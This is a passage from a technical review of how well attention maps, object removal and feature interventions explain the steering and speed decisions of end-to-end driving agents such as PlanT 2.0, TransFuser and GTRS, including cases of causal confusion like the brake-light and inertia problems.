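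Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also measured how clearly each method separates relevant from irrelevant objects, using only scenes where all three attention methods had found every relevant one. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant objects. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for measured relevance than for attention. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since an object counts as irrelevant only if its measured effect is small. Still, the brightness of an attention map greatly understates how unequal the objects' effects can be.

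The study tested only methods that need a single run of the planner. It didn't test gradients or measures that include the lengths of the value vectors, which can reverse how two inputs rank by attention weight. Its results are evidence against using attention weights to measure an object's effect on the planner, but a better measure could still be computed from the same network.

### Two vehicles can hide each other's effect

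These figures depend on the accuracy of their reference, and removing objects one at a time is known to miss some relevant objects. In the T-junction example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, two approaching cars each prevent a left turn, so removing either one leaves the plan unchanged. Both cars get a relevance of zero, although together they explain the whole stop.

If attention flags both cars in such a scene, the comparison records two false alarms and a precision of zero, even though the map is right. A stationary queue on a straight road could cause the same problem, because the next car may still keep the planned speed low after the nearest one is removed. This could explain some of the apparent false alarms on single-lane roads, but the published figures don't show how many.

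Li and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a driver stops behind another car at a red light. The annotators name the car as the cause, but the driver would have to stop even without it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that most samples in a dataset of driving scenes had no single removable object that a model's stated reasoning would tie to its manoeuvre, so the researchers had to build their removal tests on another dataset.

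One remedy, which Lusvarghi and colleagues used with Autoware, is to start from an empty road and add objects one at a time. At the T-junction, adding either car to the empty scene makes the system wait, so both count as relevant.

But adding objects to an empty road can also miss relevant ones. In the scene with slower vehicles in both lanes, the vehicle in the other lane matters because it prevents the car from overtaking the one ahead. On an otherwise empty road, it wouldn't affect the plan, so this method would classify it as irrelevant. Removal correctly identifies this vehicle as relevant, although at the T-junction it is addition that gives the correct result and removal that misses the relevant object.

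### Small effects and unfamiliar scenes

The noise floors also exclude effects that matter on the road. Suppose PlanT 2.0 plans to stop when a pedestrian is present, but would drive at 1.5 m/s without the pedestrian. The relevance is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, so the pedestrian counts as irrelevant despite being the only reason for the stop. A cyclist who shifts the planned path by one metre on average would get 0.67 and also count as irrelevant.

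This makes attention look less precise than it may be, because an object whose effect is just below the floor counts as a false alarm. If the variations are independent, averaging the plan over 16 random orders of the list would cut the noise to about a quarter and allow lower floors. Reporting precision for several floors would also show whether the objects counted as false alarms have small effects or none.

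Removing an object may also create a scene unlike any in the training data. If a line of cars is waiting for a van and the van is removed, the cars no longer have a reason to wait, but PlanT 2.0 still receives their speeds as input. The planner might slow down because the waiting cars suggest a hazard, which would make the van seem less important than it was. It might also respond erratically because the scene is strange. In either case, the measurement would accurately record what the planner does in the altered scene but would be a poor guide to why it acted as it did in the original.

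The problem is worse with camera images, where removing an object can damage its surroundings. In a scene with a group of pedestrians, Li and colleagues' method gave every pedestrian a high score, although removing one should have made little difference while the others were still crossing. When they instead painted over one pedestrian at a time in the image, the scores fell. They suspect that masking one person had also weakened the network's features for the people nearby. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, the researchers therefore had people judge several removal methods before choosing one.

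It is also unclear how far the results apply to other agents. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested one planner in two of CARLA's towns, where a separate simulator, SUMO, controlled the other traffic. The preference for the vehicle ahead may come from copying PDM-Lite, and training the same planner on a different expert would test this. Camera-based agents spread their attention over image patches, not objects, so the precision and recall measured here can't be applied directly to NEAT or CIL++.

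### Removing groups of objects

Removing objects in groups would solve much of the problem of vehicles that hide each other's effect. A test could begin by removing every object. If the plan hardly changes, the route, the road or the speed limit must explain it, rather than the objects. If the plan changes a lot but no single removal has an effect, the next step is to remove pairs, then larger groups, until it changes. At the T-junction, the smallest such group would be the two approaching cars.

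It would help to report an object's effect both when it is removed from the full scene and when it is added to the empty one. With two objects, the average of these effects is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose two cars together reduce the planned speed by 6 m/s, and either alone would do the same. Removing one car from the full scene changes nothing, while adding it to the empty scene reduces the speed by 6 m/s, so each car is credited with a reduction of 3 m/s.

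The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of objects. A scene with 30 objects has 435 pairs and more than a billion groups. Testing every pair is manageable for a small planner that takes a list of objects as input, and a search could start with vehicles whose paths cross the car's path. Attention could help choose which groups to test first, though Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's recall figures show that such a search would miss some causes.

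Gerstenecker and colleagues deleted all the traffic cones behind a construction sign at once, and PlanT 2.0 no longer planned to avoid the sign. This showed that the planner had learned to respond to the cones and didn't treat the sign as an obstacle. Deleting only one cone might have changed little, since the others would still have been there.

The main practical argument for attention is that the agent already computes it with every plan, while these tests require extra computation. But a second network can learn to predict the effects. Lusvarghi and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 simulated traffic scenes at one junction to estimate how far each vehicle would shift Autoware's planned positions. The model's typical error was 0.5 m, on effects of up to 10.4 m, and it took 0.9 milliseconds per object. Because it learned from vehicles added one at a time to an empty road, it would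 also miss vehicles that matter only in combination, just as that method does.

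## Causes of steering and speed that the pictures can miss

Removing objects from a scene can identify only causes that are objects. Driving agents also respond to their own speed, the target point and the angle of the car in its lane, none of which has its own patch in the camera image. Other causes appear in the pictures, but a viewer wouldn't guess how they affect the driving. Researchers have found both kinds by changing an agent's inputs, training data or internal features and measuring how the driving changed.

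### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration of causal confusion. Two agents learn to drive from camera images. The first agent's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second agent gets the same images with the dashboard masked. In the training images, the light is on in almost every frame where the expert is braking, so the first agent can copy the expert closely by braking when the light is on. When this agent drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second agent has to learn to respond to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

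The light and the braking are correlated because both depend on whether the expert was braking a moment earlier. That earlier braking turned the light on and usually continues, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is high. But if someone switched the light on by hand, the expert would brake no more often than usual, so $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is low. Behaviour cloning learns the first probability even though safe driving depends on the second.

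These two agents are imaginary, but de Haan and colleagues ran the same comparison in two control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some networks the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. (GABRIL's Atari tests later used a similar display.) These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the networks without the extra input, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played.

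They also cite results from agents that learned to drive in the video game GTA V. Agents that received the car's past path predicted the expert's driving better than agents that didn't, but drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

An attention or saliency map could expose the brake-light shortcut because the light is visible in the input image. A map that highlighted the dashboard but not a pedestrian would look wrong to anyone, and masking the light would then confirm that the agent relies on it. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) semantic map would not help because it has no class for dashboard lights.

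De Haan and colleagues found the true causes without any map. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs masked, ran it with many masks, and estimated how much each input helped or hurt the score. In Pong, this method kept the inputs that represented the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number.

### Staying stopped because the car is stopped

In CARLA, the car's speed causes a similar confusion. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that receives a camera image, a command and its current speed. The agent needs the speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But stationary cars in the recordings mostly stay stationary, so the agent can learn to apply no throttle at zero speed, and then never restart after a red light. The researchers call this the inertia problem. TransFuser's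 controller counters it by pushing stalled cars forward.

Suppose the expert waits at a light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. Its speed is zero in about 300 frames, and it presses the throttle in perhaps three of them. An agent that never presses the throttle when its speed is zero would match the expert on 99% of these frames but never move again after stopping.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a trip as an inertia failure if the agent stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with more training data because longer recordings contained the same correlation.

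*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) measured how often inertia ended trips for two earlier planners. On 100 trips in one CARLA town, it ended 40% of the first planner's trips and 42% of the second's, while collisions with other cars ended 25% and 35%.

Codevilla and colleagues' remedy was to train the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, an auxiliary task that encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still stalled. The remedy may also make maps more informative, because some of the speed reading's influence may shift to things in the image.

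Samsami and colleagues tried to select the true causes of speed in advance. Their method compresses a top-down picture of nearby vehicles into 128 numbers and keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed, a criterion called Granger causality. Only two of the numbers met this criterion, both related to the vehicles in front. A planner that set its speed from these two had an inertia rate of 6%.

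The selection doesn't explain the improvement, since a version that used all 128 numbers had a rate of 4%. Leaving the car's own speed out of the speed predictor's inputs isn't enough either. A third version also left it out but compressed the picture differently, and it stalled on 77% of trips.

Samsami and colleagues also omitted traffic lights from the picture, reasoning that there was usually a car in front near a light. Granger causality tests only whether one variable helps predict another, so it can't separate the effect of the car ahead from that of a red light missing from the data. The two "causes" it found may therefore be proxies for the light in some scenes.

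Neither kind of map would show that an agent is stalled because of its speed reading. Attention weights always add up to 1, so some patches of the image would still be bright, and a viewer would look for the reason there. But CIL++ adds the speed to all 300 of its image vectors, so no single patch represents it. A BEV map might show an open road and a green light. The more accurate the map, the less likely it would be that an undetected obstacle explains the stall, but the map still wouldn't show the speed reading. A simple test would be to keep the image fixed, change the speed reading from zero to 3 m/s and check whether the agent presses the throttle.

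### Steering towards the target point

Agents that receive a target point can correct their steering without recognising that they have left the lane, because target points lie in the lane centre and the expert's path always passes through them. Jaeger and colleagues tested how much this matters by training TransFuser with either target points or commands such as "turn right". They also trained a version with commands and extra images from a shifted and rotated camera, a common way to teach recovery from steering errors.

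| Route signal | Shifted images | Route completion | Route deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 56 ± 12% | 0.86 | 32 ± 8 |
| Command | Yes | 54 ± 4% | 0.99 | 35 ± 3 |
| Target point | No | 84 ± 7% | 0.00 | 39 ± 9 |

A route deviation means the car took a wrong turn or ended up more than 30 m from its lane. The driving scores differ no more than they vary between training runs, but the agent with target points completed far more of each route and never deviated from it.

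Jaeger and colleagues then forced the car out of its lane and looked at the predicted waypoints. In both agents they inspected, TransFuser and LAV, the waypoints led to the nearest target point. If the car is 2 m left of the lane centre and the target point is 10 m ahead, heading for that point means steering about 11 degrees to the right, back towards the lane centre. Each target point thus gives the agent a chance to correct its accumulated error.

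The same behavior is dangerous at a bend. If the target point is around a corner, 20 m ahead and 20 m to the right, the direct line to it cuts across the corner at 45 degrees. TransFuser made this kind of error in the night-time scene where its BEV map showed the road accurately but its waypoints led into the opposite lane.

While the car is recovering, a camera attention map can't show the target point, but it might highlight the kerb or the lane markings. A viewer would probably conclude that the agent had used them to recognise its error, although it might have been steering towards the target point.

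A BEV map can help if someone draws the target point and the waypoints on it, as Jaeger and colleagues did. If the waypoints leave the road and head for the target point, there is strong reason to suspect that the target point is causing the steering. Moving the target point on a fixed frame and recomputing the waypoints would directly test this for that scene.

### Slowing down because the future is uncertain

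Jaeger and colleagues also found that low speed can have a cause other than an object or an input. Their expert chooses one of four target speeds: 29 km/h for normal driving, 18 in intersections, 7 near pedestrians and 0 for stopping. But the speeds implied by TransFuser's waypoints were spread over the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

This happens because the agent can give only one set of waypoints, even when the scene has several possible futures. Suppose the agent is approaching a green light. If the light stays green, the expert will drive at 8 m/s, and waypoints half a second apart will be 4 m apart. If the light turns red and the car stops, the waypoints will converge on one spot. A compromise between these futures might put the waypoints 2 m apart, which the controller converts to 4 m/s.

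When training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average. Agents like TransFuser typically minimise absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median. But if the two futures are equally likely, every spacing from 0 to 4 m has the same expected absolute error, so this loss penalises intermediate speeds no more than the two extremes.

The compromise can prevent collisions. In one published scene, a cyclist cuts into the car's path, and the car stops in time because it has already slowed down. To test the effect, Jaeger and colleagues built a version that predicts the path separately and gives a probability for each of the four speeds. They compared two ways of turning these probabilities into a target speed.

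| Output | Vehicle collisions per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 0.70 | 49 ± 8 |
| Path and most likely speed | 1.25 | 40 ± 1 |
| Path and probability-weighted speed | 0.83 | 50 ± 3 |

If the agent assigns 60% to 8 m/s and 40% to stopping, choosing the most likely speed gives a target of 8 m/s, while averaging the speeds weighted by their probabilities gives 4.8 m/s. Averaging slows the car when the agent is uncertain, and it cut collisions by about a third compared with always choosing the most likely speed.

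A camera attention map might highlight the green light in such a scene, and the light could be why the car slowed down. But a viewer might think that slowing for a green light was a mistake. A BEV map has the same limitation, since it shows the light's current colour but not the chance that it will change. The four speed probabilities would be more useful than either map for explaining the slowdown, although they don't identify the object that made the agent uncertain.

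### Moving obstacles and turning the car

Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the input of PlanT 2.0, the planner that receives a list of objects, and recorded how its plan changed.

| Change to the scene | Resulting plan |
|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane | Still swerves as if they were in the car's own lane |
| Roadworks moved to the right, beside the road | Still adjusts the path to avoid them |
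| Cones deleted, warning sign left in place | No longer avoids the sign |
| Car placed closer to the roadworks | Changes lane too gradually and hits them |
| Car rotated by 10–15 degrees or more, with oncoming traffic | Speed jumps to that of normal driving |
| Car placed less than 6 m from a parked car about to pull out | Drives at 36 km/h instead of waiting |
| Speed limit raised from 50 to 100 and 120 km/h, with a pedestrian crossing | Stops closer to the pedestrian |

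Several of the planner's errors have been traced to a lack of variety in CARLA. Its roadworks look alike, so the planner can learn to swerve whenever cones are present, without checking whether they block its lane. The expert, PDM-Lite, changes lanes along nearly the same path each time, so the planner has hardly any examples of sharper lane changes.

Rotation has an effect because the expert behaves predictably. PDM-Lite pulls out to overtake only when the road is free, and the training data contains only successful drives. In the recordings, a car that is already at an angle to its lane therefore nearly always has a clear road, so the angle predicts that the car will go. Training the planner on some shifted and rotated positions weakened this shortcut but didn't remove it.

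The parked-car error starts with early braking. The arrangement of parked cars in this CARLA scenario is unique, so the planner can brake before the parked car moves. But when that car pulls out depends partly on the agent's speed, and braking early delays it. The agent can then end up close to a car that still hasn't moved, a situation missing from the training data, and it accelerates into the car's path.

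The speed-limit result may be a side effect of avoiding another shortcut. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out the car's own speed because it led to causal confusion, and the planner seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. When the limit is higher, the planner stops later, as it would for a faster car with a longer braking distance, even if the car is moving slowly.

An attention map over objects could correctly highlight the cones at the roadworks and still mislead. In an ordinary scene, a viewer would assume that the planner was avoiding the cones because they blocked the lane. Only moving the cones shows that their position matters much less than it should.

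When the car is rotated, an attention map has no single object to highlight, because the rotation changes the picture of the road and the coordinates of every object relative to the car. The attention weights might be high on the oncoming cars even though the plan does not account for them. A BEV map would show the car at an angle and the traffic ahead, so a viewer could see that the plan was dangerous but not that the angle had caused it.

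These findings come from only four scenes for the rotation test and one for the parked car, and some of the altered scenes are unlike anything in the training data. The findings still matter for safety because a small error can put the car at an unusual angle or distance during a real drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect camera-based agents in CARLA to have similar faults, since the faults come mostly from the data and the expert, but they tested only PlanT 2.0.

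### Missing and leaked cues

An agent can also change its plan when something disappears from view. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* describes how TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, passes roadworks in the opposite lane. It plans to return to its own lane as long as the cones are in the camera image. Once they leave the image, it plans to stay in the wrong lane and often hits oncoming traffic, although the lidar still detects the cones. An attention map of the later frame can't highlight cones that the camera no longer shows, so a viewer would have to compare it with earlier frames.

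Sometimes the expert's reason for braking was never clearly visible. The default PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, because it reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator. The same paper adjusted the expert to brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was easier to see. Agents trained on the new recordings had about a quarter as many collisions with pedestrians, while the expert's collision rate stayed the same. An agent that copies the early braking may have to rely on other cues, such as the parked vehicle, so a map that highlighted this vehicle could be faithful even though it would look wrong.

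The opposite problem is a leak, in which the images contain information that the camera shouldn't show. Kieto trained a small CARLA agent on images that included green dots along the route, which were debugging marks drawn in the simulated world. The dots were also present when the agent drove. The agent may have steered by them, but Kieto didn't test it without them, and the agent also received the lane waypoints as a separate input.

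A saliency map over the image could show that the agent relies on the dots. The agent's attention weights could not show this, because its transformer compares five moments in time rather than parts of the image. A BEV map of roads and vehicles would also omit the dots.

### Switching off inputs and internal features

Researchers can also test inputs that don't appear in an image by switching them off. Li, Li and colleagues did this in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), using a CARLA agent that receives BEV features from its cameras and lidar along with separate data on the route, the road map, obstacles and traffic signs. They set one input at a time to zero and measured how well the agent drove. Removing the BEV features worsened its driving by far the most. Removing the map, the command, the stop signs or the obstacle list made no significant difference.

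Li and colleagues conclude that these last four inputs are unimportant for planning. A more cautious conclusion is that the agent can do without any one of them. The BEV features may also contain the obstacles, and the dense route makes the command largely redundant. The agent was also trained with randomly masked inputs. Removing one source of information may change nothing while another remains, just as removing one of two cars that block the same turn leaves the turn blocked.

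In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) switched off features inside the networks of two planners, GTRS and iPad. They studied the planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real driving rather than the CARLA simulator. GTRS scores many candidate paths and has a separate output for each criterion, such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

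GTRS computes a vector $x$ for each candidate path just before scoring it. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, was trained to approximate $x$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a learned dictionary of 256 directions and at most 64 of the numbers in $z$ are active at once. Each number, or feature, is meant to represent one recognisable thing. Features were named by looking at the scenes that activated them most.

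They then measured how much feature $i$ influences output $h$:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar z_i)}\big)\big|\Big]$$

Here $f_h(z)$ is the score from output $h$, and $z^{(i \leftarrow \bar z_i)}$ is the same features with feature $i$ replaced by its average value. A large $I_{h,i}$ means the score depends on that feature.

A group of features that was active when there was a vehicle ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard explain this as a learned correlation, since a close vehicle in front is often waiting at a junction. Behaviour cloning also permits this confusion between a red light and the car ahead, and this result is evidence of it inside a trained planner.

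However, people named the features by looking at example scenes, and scenes with a close vehicle ahead often contain traffic lights too, so a "vehicle ahead" feature may partly represent the light. Deleting the vehicle from the scene and checking whether the traffic-light score changes would help settle this. The practical effect seems small, because the planner already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights.

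In a separate test, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero that seemed to harm several scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner became more careful. This shows that the three features affected which paths it chose. The traffic-light score barely changed, so the test isn't evidence about the traffic-light shortcut.

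An attention map can show that GTRS gathers information from the part of the image with the vehicle ahead, which looks sensible because a driver should watch that vehicle. The feature intervention shows which scores that information changes, including one that it arguably shouldn't. But the intervention depends on the names people give to the features and on an autoencoder that slightly worsens the driving. It also doesn't show where in the image the information came from. Motzkus and Bernhard used relevance maps for that, and warn that these maps can mislead when a feature represents something spread over the scene, such as lighting.

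### What each kind of picture can display

In the table, "yes" means that the picture can show the cause, though it may not show whether or how the cause affected steering or speed. The object-attention column describes PlanT 2.0.

| Cause | Attention over the camera image | Attention over objects | BEV semantic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering** | | | |
| Lane markings and road edges | Yes | Only as one item for the whole road | Yes |
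| Target point or route | No | Yes, the route is one item | Only if someone adds it |
| Car's angle in its lane | No | No | Yes |
| Waypoints drawn on the road | Yes | Not an input | No |
| **Speed** | | | |
| Vehicle or pedestrian | Yes, if visible | Yes | Yes, if the map has the class |
| Red light | Yes, if visible | Yes | Yes, if the map has the class |
| Brake light on the dashboard | Yes | Not an input | No |
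| Car's own speed | No | Not an input | No |
| Speed limit | Only as a visible sign | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty about what happens next | No | No | No |

The missing causes of steering are mostly places or directions, so developers could add many of them to a BEV map by drawing the target point, the route and the planned path. The missing causes of speed are mostly numbers and probabilities, which developers would have to display next to the map. A viewer would still need to see how the plan changes when these values change.
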